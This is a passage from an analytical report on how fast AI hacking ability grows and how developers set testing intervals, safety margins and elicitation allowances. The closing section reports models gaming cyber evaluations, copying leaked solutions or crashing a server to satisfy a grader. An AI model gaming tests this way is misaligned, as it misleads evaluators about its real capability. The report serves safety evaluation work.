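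Improvements in coding don't carry over equally to all hacking skills. In Irregular's tests, exploitation improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but evasion hardly did. Staying hidden depends on knowing what defenders watch for, and ordinary coding work gives a model little practice at that. Nobody has published an experiment that would settle how much coding practice contributes to hacking ability. One such experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in their coding practice and compare how well they hack.

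Coding is also one of the main things customers buy, so developers release improved versions often. AISI dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 to February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview to April 2026. All three would fit within one six-month interval. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and, by November, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a developer ran a full round only every six months, several of these versions would reach users after only lighter checks.

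A minor version update can bring a large gain. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median solution took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. A test that records only success or failure might not show this kind of change. A model can also improve without a change of name. AISI tested Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint (a saved version from further along in training). The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a cyber range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

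### How much growth an interval has to cover

If ability doubles at a steady rate, growth over an interval is:

growth = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

The exponent is the number of doublings in the interval. With a six-month interval and a doubling time of eight months, the exponent is 0.75 and the growth factor is about 1.7. With a doubling time of four months, the exponent is 1.5 and the growth factor is about 2.8. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months gives an exponent of about 1.28 and a growth factor of about 2.4.

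| Estimate | Tasks and success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber, 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.5 times |
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber, 50% | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times |
| METR's original estimate | Software, 50% | Since 2019 | 7 months | 1.8 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber, 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times |
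| Peters | Cyber, 50% | About five years to mid-2025 | 5 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times |
| METR's data, as analysed by AISI | Software, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.7 times |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Software | Recent models | 3.6 months | 3.2 times |

By the same formula, a margin based on an outdated doubling time can run out before the next test. A developer that tests every six months and assumes a doubling time of eight months would leave room for 1.7-fold growth. At AISI's newer rate, its models would outgrow that margin in three and a half months, so it would have to test almost twice as often or widen the margin.

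These factors apply directly to a threshold that the developer states as a time horizon, such as the eight-hour cyber tier in METR's draft framework. If a model's time horizon can grow by a factor of 2.4 before the next round, a model that manages 3.3 hours today could reach eight hours by then. If the factor is 1.7, a model could reach eight hours from about 4.8. Neither starting figure allows for measurement error or for users getting more out of a model after its release.

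If a threshold is based on test scores, the developer has to convert growth in time horizon into an expected change in score, because a model with 2.4 times the time horizon does not solve 2.4 times as many challenges. Suppose that a model's success rate falls from 80 to 50 percent when tasks become five times as long, and that success follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. If its time horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, a model that solves half of the eight-hour tasks would then solve about 68 percent of them, and one that solves 5 percent would solve about 10 percent. The same progress can therefore produce a large or small change in score depending on where the model starts, and a developer that watches only a very hard test may see little change until late.

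### Jumps between generations

The formula assumes steady progress, but a developer's best model stays the same for weeks or months and is then replaced by a better one, so progress comes in steps.

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of a large improvement. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range to date, a company network with stronger security controls than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished. AISI had spent five months building the range, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had expected it to last much longer.

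The size of that step depends on the test. Irregular gave the same two models 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and the number solved rose from 34 (15 percent) to 86 (38 percent). That is a big improvement, but much smaller than going from zero to 100 percent. Neither model solved any challenges in Irregular's hardest group. Zero Energy probably exaggerates the jump because a model gets credit only for a complete attack, as in the earlier four-stage example.

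Even under that explanation, a sudden change in the rate of complete attacks can be a sudden change in danger, because an attacker also needs the whole attack to work. OpenAI's own assessments also jumped, from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for GPT-6 Astra.

Running a full evaluation round before each release keeps an untested generation from reaching customers, but it gives the developer little time to prepare safeguards. If one generation is clearly below the threshold and the next is above it, the developer first learns that safeguards are needed when it tests the model that needs them. The developer then has to delay the release or rush the safeguards.

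### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

The assumption of steady growth also fails if the pace increases. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company. The team saw benchmark results for released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

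METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on tasks with checkable answers. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the index gave a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

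The cause of the acceleration matters when choosing how to measure the interval between evaluations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. A developer that set its interval by raw training compute would have kept testing at the old rate while its models improved twice as fast. If it had used effective compute instead, it would have tested more often, provided it measured the gains from better algorithms correctly.

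The factor of two is uncertain for several reasons. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic had improved relatively slowly in the past, so some of its acceleration may be catching up, and its models may have become too closely fitted to the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but the results from unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

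METR did not measure hacking separately. The finding probably applies better to most cyber tests, which are well-specified tasks with checkable answers, than to real attacks, in which the goal may be vague and defenders respond. If the pace of cyber progress doubles, the growth factor over a fixed interval is squared, so AISI's estimate of 2.4-fold growth in six months would become 5.9-fold. This calculation is pessimistic because AISI's estimate already includes a few months of the faster period.

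The margin is sensitive to the estimate of acceleration. Six-month growth in cyber would be about 2.6 times with METR's lowest variant, 1.1, and 13 times with its highest, 2.9. A developer could accommodate the low figure by adjusting its margin slightly, but a six-month interval between evaluations would make little sense with the high one.

The pace could also change within a single interval. Cotra argues that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so the acceleration may compound. But each new algorithmic improvement takes more work to find than the last, and research still needs computing power for experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the start of a six-month interval and half that by the end, with the pace rising evenly, growth would be about 3.8-fold, compared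 with 2.4-fold at a constant pace. A developer that measured the pace at the start and assumed it would hold would then set its warning level too high.

### Have the trends been smooth on average?

People who expect steady progress can reply that individual models often look like breaks from the trend but barely change it. AISI's estimate of the doubling time hardly changed when it left out any one model. In METR's software data, adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to four, although the model was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. A developer that in early 2025 had planned for a doubling every four months would have been roughly right about software for more than a year. Growth could also slow if developers run out of room to expand reinforcement learning.

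This is strong evidence that progress is regular enough to forecast, and it supports using a doubling time to plan for the next year or two. It is a weaker guide to the next six months at a single company, because AISI fits its curve to the best models available at each time, whoever made them. Sudden improvements by different companies can therefore look like a smooth trend when combined.

Suppose two companies take turns releasing the best model, with a new model every four months that is twice as capable as the other company's latest. Overall, the best model's capability doubles every four months, and the formula gives growth of 2.8 times in six months. But each company releases only every eight months, and each of its models is four times as capable as its previous one. In a given six-month interval, a company's best model may not change at all, or it may improve fourfold. A margin of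 2.8 times would be right on average but too small whenever the company released a model during the interval.

A developer knows its own release schedule and has early results from the models it is training, so it can predict improvement better than by extrapolating the public trend. It can start from the largest improvement between its past generations and consider whether the next could be larger. For cyber in late 2026, the doubling time of 4.7 months is better treated as a minimum pace than as a forecast, because the two models that exceeded AISI's trend came out after that estimate and GPT-6 Astra has since solved a cyber range that its predecessor could not.

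## How much a released model can gain from better elicitation

A released model can get better at hacking without further training as users improve their prompts and scaffolds and spend more on running it. These gains add to the progress from new models, and a developer that tests a model only before release will not measure them.

### How the same model improves

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a mid-sized open model hacking challenges from a competition for high school students. When the model failed, it read the record of its attempt and rewrote its instructions before trying again. This method takes one extra model call per attempt, and it solved more challenges than retrying with the original instructions.

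Scaffolds offer more to adjust, because they control how the model plans, which results it sees and what it remembers. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that revises itself. After a failed attempt, the model diagnoses what went wrong and edits the scaffold, while the program keeps several competing versions and develops the most promising ones. The team tested it with four open models on capture-the-flag challenges, simulated break-ins and real software vulnerabilities. As a baseline, each model made 16 separate attempts at every task in a simple, fixed scaffold, and a task counted as solved if any attempt worked. The self-revising scaffold, also limited to 16 attempts, solved on average 13.6 percentage points more of the tasks, with gains ranging from 5 to 39 points.

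That average probably overstates what a user could add to a well-tested model. The simple scaffold was deliberately minimal, so a developer that tests with a good scaffold has already captured part of the gain. The count of attempts also excludes the calls the self-revising scaffold makes to the model to diagnose failures and make edits.

New tools can give a model abilities it lacked, such as web search, or let it run for longer. In its long tests, AISI used a tool that compresses the record of the model's work so far, because the record would otherwise become too long for the model to read at once.

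Repeated attempts help less than independent attempts would, because a model that misunderstands a challenge tends to misunderstand it every time. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, going from four attempts to 16 in the unchanged scaffold raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Learning from each failure worked much better than starting over.

Several agents can also work at once, either on different parts of one task or on many targets. In the results Fan and colleagues list for systems built by other researchers, the multi-agent system did better than the single-agent system in 13 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. The systems differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that the number of agents made the difference. Spreading agents across many targets doesn't make the model better at attacking any one of them, but it can increase the total harm. A test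 on one target at a time would miss that increase, which matters for Google's cyber threshold because Google defines it by harm.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, though only slightly compared with the original training. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs on practice challenges, and it then did better on challenges it had not seen. Training on the same runs for twice as long made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

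They also compared five methods (repeated attempts, longer runs, rewritten prompts, redesigned scaffolds and fine-tuning) under a fixed budget of eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36. The best method, rewriting the prompt between attempts, raised the model's success rate from 58 percent to over 80 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent. This suggests that a large improvement can take little money and expertise. But they tested only one model on easy challenges, so the result is weak evidence of how much a frontier model would gain on a hard attack.

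### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement in percentage points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a safety margin stated in effective compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement:

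compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that, without the new technique, performs as well as the first model does with it. Suppose a model scores 40 percent, and a better scaffold raises that to 60. If a model from the same family would need five times as much computation to train to score 60 without the scaffold, the gain is 5.

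The paper by Davidson and colleagues is from December 2023, so its figures are out of date. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. They ran no experiments of their own and used other researchers' results. Those results often showed only that a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a minimum for the gain.

| Technique | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of running the model |
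|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning the model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent that explores several solutions and learns from mistakes | Coding | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
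| Better selection among thousands of candidate programs | Coding | About 6 | About 0.45% | Less than 2 times |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and a computer checked | Coding | More than 22 | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can afford this fine-tuning, and far more can write a better prompt.

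A single gain of this size could use up most of the sixfold buffer in effective compute that Anthropic and Google once planned, and all of a fourfold buffer. Suppose a model has 10 units of effective compute and the capability threshold is at 60. A new technique with a gain of 5 would make the model perform as though it had 50 units. That leaves only a factor of 1.2 for all other improvements, and new training would use that up in about five weeks if effective compute grows sixfold a year. With a fourfold buffer, the threshold would be at 40 units, and the technique alone would take the model past it. A gain of 20 would make the model perform as though it had 200 units, well past either threshold.

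The calculation holds only for techniques that the testers did not use. If the testers' own scaffold provides a tenfold gain and users later reach a thirtyfold gain, the model has improved by a factor of three since the test. Even that improvement would leave only a factor of two in a sixfold buffer.

There are good reasons not to apply the 2023 figures directly to cyber in 2026. None of the tasks in the table involved hacking. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best, and a very high gain may mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark. For step-by-step reasoning, Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates from a different set of models. Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply, since the techniques often fix the same mistakes. Developers have since built some of these techniques into the models, most obviously step-by-step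 reasoning, so a test in 2026 starts from a much better baseline.

The paper's practical advice has held up better. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best available techniques, treating the result as the minimum the model can do, and acting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. One way to act early is to lower the pass mark. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10 percent of the time.

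### Cyber performance and the token budget

The best recent evidence for cyber concerns how long a model is allowed to work. Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model may use on each task, which keeps tests affordable and easy to compare. The cap mattered little for older models, which soon drifted off task or got stuck repeating the same command.

In early 2026, AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action and its result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also benefited from larger budgets,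 but less than recent ones.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, 100 million tokens would give about 35 percent. The samples were too small to measure success rates precisely, but a developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens could still think a model was well below a threshold it could reach if users let it run longer.

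Longer tasks show the effect most clearly. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A later version of the model finished in six of ten attempts. AISI thought performance would probably keep improving with budgets above 100 million tokens. The range is easier than a real attack because its network is small and undefended, and the model starts with access to it.

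AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are usually the ones most like a serious attack.

A larger token budget also lengthens time horizons. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80 percent time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, AISI estimates an increase from roughly two hours to 14, but the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

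At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would take about 13 months to bring the same sevenfold increase. If effective compute grew sixfold a year, it would also grow about sevenfold in 13 months, which is more than the sixfold buffer that Google and Anthropic once planned. This conversion is rough, and it applies in full only to a developer that tests with 2.5 million tokens. A developer that already tests with 50 million tokens has to allow only for the further gains users can achieve.

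The larger budget also makes recent progress look about 60 percent steeper, so the 4.7-month figure is partly a product of the cap.

Almost anyone could afford these budgets. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million-token limit and less than $60 for the most expensive. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 per run. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about money would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but one determined to get into a particular system might spend well beyond that.

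Extra budget doesn't help with every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs on an offensive benchmark, Cybench, and a defensive one, BOTS v1, and calculates what each would have scored with a lower spending limit. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but more spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1. A possible explanation, according to AISI, is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. An exploit either gives access or it doesn't, whereas a defender reading logs may get no clear sign of having found the right answer. One benchmark on each side is too little evidence to conclude that larger budgets generally favour attackers.

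### Who can make these gains

Any customer of a model hosted on the developer's servers can change the prompt, scaffold, tools, number of attempts, length of runs and number of agents without changing the model itself. But the developer can see the requests and can limit or suspend an account that appears to be preparing an attack. Davidson and colleagues suggest that good monitoring of this kind could reduce the need for a buffer. The monitoring would have to detect users who split an attack into innocent-looking requests or spread it over several accounts.

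Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service that the developer runs and can supervise. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model without that supervision.

If a developer made a specialised cyber model by training a general model further on security work, any rise in scores would directly measure how much fine-tuning could add to the general version. The 2026 releases are hard to use in this way. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) advertised "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" but presented the model as Google's next frontier model, so any lead over earlier Gemini models could come from better training in general. Claude Mythos 5 looks more like a cyber version of a general model, but it is Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so comparing the two doesn't show what further training would add.

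In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, tied with Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model. This is weak evidence against large gains from specialisation, but it is also a poor test because different companies made the two models. A good test would compare the same base model before and after cyber training, with the same scaffold and token budget.

### Why open-weight models need a wider margin

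Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't stop people from fine-tuning it to improve its hacking or remove its refusals, and can't monitor requests or suspend users. The safety margin therefore has to cover fine-tuning as well as all the gains available to ordinary customers.

The margin for an open-weight model also has to cover these gains for longer. If a hosted model becomes more dangerous than expected, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Copies of an open-weight model remain in circulation while scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper. Suppose better elicitation is equivalent to doubling a model's effective compute each year. A developer that reviews its hosted model after six months, and can act on what it finds, needs a margin that covers an increase of about 1.4 times in effective compute. If people will use an open-weight model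 for three years, its developer needs a margin that covers an eightfold increase, plus any gains from fine-tuning.

One could object that this overstates the difference. The easiest improvements come first, so gains may slow, and within a year or so attackers will probably have a better open model, after which the old one adds little to the total danger. This is a reasonable argument for not planning around a model's entire lifetime, but it is less reassuring if the newer model's developer reasoned the same way.

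How soon a better open model arrives depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI estimated the lag at four to eight months, using data up to October 2025. By June 2026, Uren (2026), a cybersecurity commentator, was arguing that open models had caught up, which made the debate over restricting Claude Mythos moot. Even if the lag is eight months, a developer that restricts access to a closed model delays wider access to the same ability by only months. The developer of an open model may therefore reach that ability a few months after a closed model first needs strong safeguards, with no dependable way to apply them to its own model.

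A developer can narrow this uncertainty by fine-tuning the model for hacking before deciding whether to publish the weights. The margin then has to cover only the further gains that outsiders might achieve over the years after release.

### Attackers with cheap open models

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on how attackers were using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The agency attributed much of the rise to attackers combining ready-made attack frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

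The frameworks are scaffolds that people wrote for authorised security testing and attackers took over. According to the NCSC, they work faster than human attackers who lack such tools, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. A test before release can easily miss this kind of gain, because it comes from software that the model's developer neither wrote nor controls. The resellers, by contrast, let attackers use hosted models without going through the developer's own checks on customers.

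The attacks were still fairly basic. They exploited no new weaknesses, the activity was noisy enough to detect easily, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. However, the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. The report is good evidence that elicitation after release matters in practice, but it doesn't show that any open model had reached a threshold such as Cyber Uplift Level 1. Scaffolds and models both improved during 2026, so the report also can't show how much each contributed.

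The harm could still become severe without any new technique. Martin reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was worried about weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated, which attackers can now find and exploit at scale. If a threshold is defined by total harm, many simple attacks could matter as much as one sophisticated attack. Tests built around the hardest attacks would give little warning of that harm.

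### Can strong testing replace the allowance?

If a developer tests with an excellent scaffold, a very large budget and some fine-tuning, users may find few further gains, so the allowance for later elicitation could be very small or unnecessary. Some evidence supports this. Davidson and colleagues thought that simple methods, such as taking the best of several answers, might give one-time gains. On a software engineering benchmark, the best scaffolds from outside developers added almost 40 percent to the average success rate in late 2024, but AISI later saw signs that this advantage was shrinking. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy or developers hadn't yet had time to build scaffolds for the newest models.

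Strong testing makes the allowance smaller but can't remove it, because testers can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet. *CyberEvolver* tested models including a version of Qwen3-235B released in July 2025, about ten months before the study. On the simulated break-ins, that model solved 24 percent of the scenarios with 16 ordinary attempts and 64 percent with the self-revising scaffold. Testers in July 2025 would have gained almost nothing from going beyond four ordinary attempts. They could have tried a cruder way of redesigning the scaffold, which Wei and colleagues had published that May, but they would have needed considerable foresight to anticipate the full gain.

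A released model can also gain when users spend more on it than the testers did. If scores are still rising at the end of a test, users can do better by spending more, and falling prices will let more of them do so. The developer can at least estimate this part of the allowance from the test itself. In the earlier invented example, the capability threshold was 80 of 100 tasks. Suppose the developer's latest model solves 62, and the last few doublings of the budget each added five tasks. If users could plausibly spend four times as much as the testers before the next evaluation round, that is two more doublings, so the developer should allow for another ten tasks, which would take the model to 72. If the score had stopped rising well before the end of the test, the developer could allow for almost no gain from extra spending. For this reason, AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores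 against budget instead of a single score.

If a model's results level off with repeated attempts, that is reassuring only about the scaffold used. In the *CyberEvolver* tests, results had almost levelled off after four attempts, but a different scaffold still improved them a great deal.

### How testers compare with a determined attacker

Wei and colleagues reviewed how testers had tried to get better results from models in earlier cyber tests. OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts per challenge, and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. The UK and US government institutes gave OpenAI's o1 ten attempts, with up to 100 rounds of interaction in each. None of these testers had the model refine its prompts or scaffold between attempts, or fine-tuned it on its own successes, although all three methods had improved a model's results for a few dollars.

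Testers have become more thorough since then. AISI now allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and Google DeepMind gives models as many as 200 attempts at a challenge. Testers can also get models before release and with safeguards switched off, whereas an attacker using a hosted model loses time to refusals and suspended accounts. A good evaluation team probably gets more out of a model than the attackers in the NCSC's report do, since those attackers mostly run borrowed frameworks on cheap models.

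Testers would find it harder to match a well-funded criminal group or an intelligence service, mainly because such attackers can concentrate their effort. At AISI's average of $10 a run, ten attempts at each of its 95 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $9,500. An attacker with the same money could make 950 runs at one target, use each failure to improve the next attempt, and continue for months. An evaluation team has to cover many tasks before a release date and then move on to the next model. Testers could match an attacker's effort on a few tasks by giving specialists weeks to work on the most important ones, which would give some idea of how much the ordinary tests miss.

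The value of repeated attempts depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those that change with every attempt. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can try as often as they like, but a live network may lock them out after a few failures. Most test environments can be reset, so scores based on many attempts are a fair guide to how well a model finds software flaws but probably exaggerate its chances against a well-defended network.

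## Errors in measuring cyber capability near a threshold

A tester who matches an attacker's effort can still misjudge how far a model is from a threshold, because a cyber test covers only a small sample of the attacks that matter and reproduces each one imperfectly. Adding challenges reduces the random error from the small sample but not the error from imperfect reproduction, which can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

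### Few challenges

Decisions about cyber thresholds often rest on far fewer challenges than developers run, because a challenge that every recent model solves, or that none can, gives little information about how close a model is to the threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists 100 capture-the-flag challenges for OpenAI's o3 and 97 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, along with a few cyber ranges. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind relied mainly on 12 hard challenges and 13 harder ones.

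If a model solves 6 of 12 challenges, the best guess is that it would solve half of all challenges of that kind. But a model that can solve only 30 percent of them would still solve at least 6 of 12 about 12 percent of the time. The solve rates reasonably compatible with a score of 6 of 12 run from about 21 to 79 percent. This range is the 95 percent confidence interval from the standard exact method, which excludes a rate only if it would produce a score of six or more, or of six or fewer, less than 2.5 percent of the time.

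The calculation is simpler for a model that solves none of 13. If the underlying solve rate is p, the chance of failing all 13 is (1 − p)^13. Setting that chance to 2.5 percent gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.25

A model that solved nothing in the test might therefore be able to solve almost a quarter of such challenges.

| Result | What the testers counted | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
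|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | Different challenges | 21% to 79% |
| 11 of 12 | Different challenges | 62% to nearly 100% |
| 0 of 13 | Different challenges | 0% to 25% |
| 3 of 10 | Attempts at one cyber range | 7% to 65% |
| 12 of 12 | Attempts at one cyber range | 74% to 100% |

For a set of different challenges, the intervals are calculated as if the challenges were drawn at random from all the relevant ones and success on one were independent of success on another. Neither condition fully holds, because designers pick the challenges and many of them need the same skills, so a model that lacks one skill may fail several at once. If this overlap made 12 challenges equivalent to only six independent ones, a score of one half would be compatible with any success rate from 12 to 88 percent. The intervals also don't account for differences between the challenges and real attacks, so they are best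 treated as the minimum uncertainty.

Adding challenges reduces the uncertainty only slowly. A model would have to fail 72 out of 72 challenges before the upper bound on its success rate fell to 5 percent, and realistic multi-stage challenges take a long time to build.

Cyber ranges have a different weakness, because testers make many attempts at very few targets. Ten attempts at one network are weak evidence of how a model would do on others, and even the result on that network can depend heavily on luck. For example, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and its newer checkpoint finished it in six. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least three more successes about 13 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which AISI also reported, is better evidence of improvement.

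### What counts as solved

A score also depends on how many attempts the testers allow, and Google DeepMind has varied this number between models. It reports giving Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge, Gemini 3 Pro 75, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. A model that solves a challenge in 1 percent of its attempts has about a 40 percent chance of getting credit for it with 50 attempts and an 87 percent chance with 200.

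Gemini 3 Pro also had more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this prevents a strict comparison between models, and says it cares more about measuring the newest ones accurately. That is the right priority for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. But the scores are then a poor measure of how fast models are improving, because some of the rise may come from better testing.

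A model that solves a challenge once in 200 attempts gets the same credit as one that solves it 150 times, though it is far less reliable. One success in 200 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 percent. The difference in reliability matters a great deal to an attacker whose failures might alert the defenders. If each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of locking the attacker out for good, a model that succeeds in 0.5 percent of attempts would get in before being locked out in about 9 percent of cases, and one that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts would do so in about 98 percent.

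This scoring rule can also hide progress. With 75 attempts, a model that solves a challenge on 5 percent of attempts has a 98 percent chance of getting credit for it, so a later model that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts can hardly score any higher. Developers could avoid this by publishing the success rate for each challenge alongside the number solved.

A model that fails a challenge in all 75 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 5 percent.

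### Tests that are too easy or too hard

When a model solves nearly every challenge, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. Models can approach that point quickly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but about a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

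AISI's Zero Energy range is already saturated. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. This shows that the model can reliably break into the range's network, but not how much stronger a network's defences would need to be to stop it.

Saturation also makes tied scores hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two models could be equally capable, or the benchmarks could be too easy to separate them.

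A test that is too hard also hides differences between models, since they all score zero until one suddenly succeeds. Partial credit can reveal some of those differences. On The Last Ones, a test with a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Counting only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as much weaker models. But steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of 32 isn't necessarily halfway to completing the attack.

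### Leaked solutions and shortcuts

A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two ways this happens. They used an AI tool to search past test records from their employer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

Solution contamination occurs when a model gets information during a test that reveals the answer. Cybench, for example, takes its 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and many competitors have posted their solutions online. CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 had sometimes looked up these solutions and copied the hidden text. Models also found one solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Unlike having seen the answer in training, this can happen even with a challenge published after the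 model's release.

Grader gaming occurs when a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. CVE-Bench tasks require a model to exploit a particular known flaw, but some count as solved if the target server stops responding. GPT-4o passed one by flooding the server with random data until it crashed. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3 percent of the Cybench records and 4.8 percent of those from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench.

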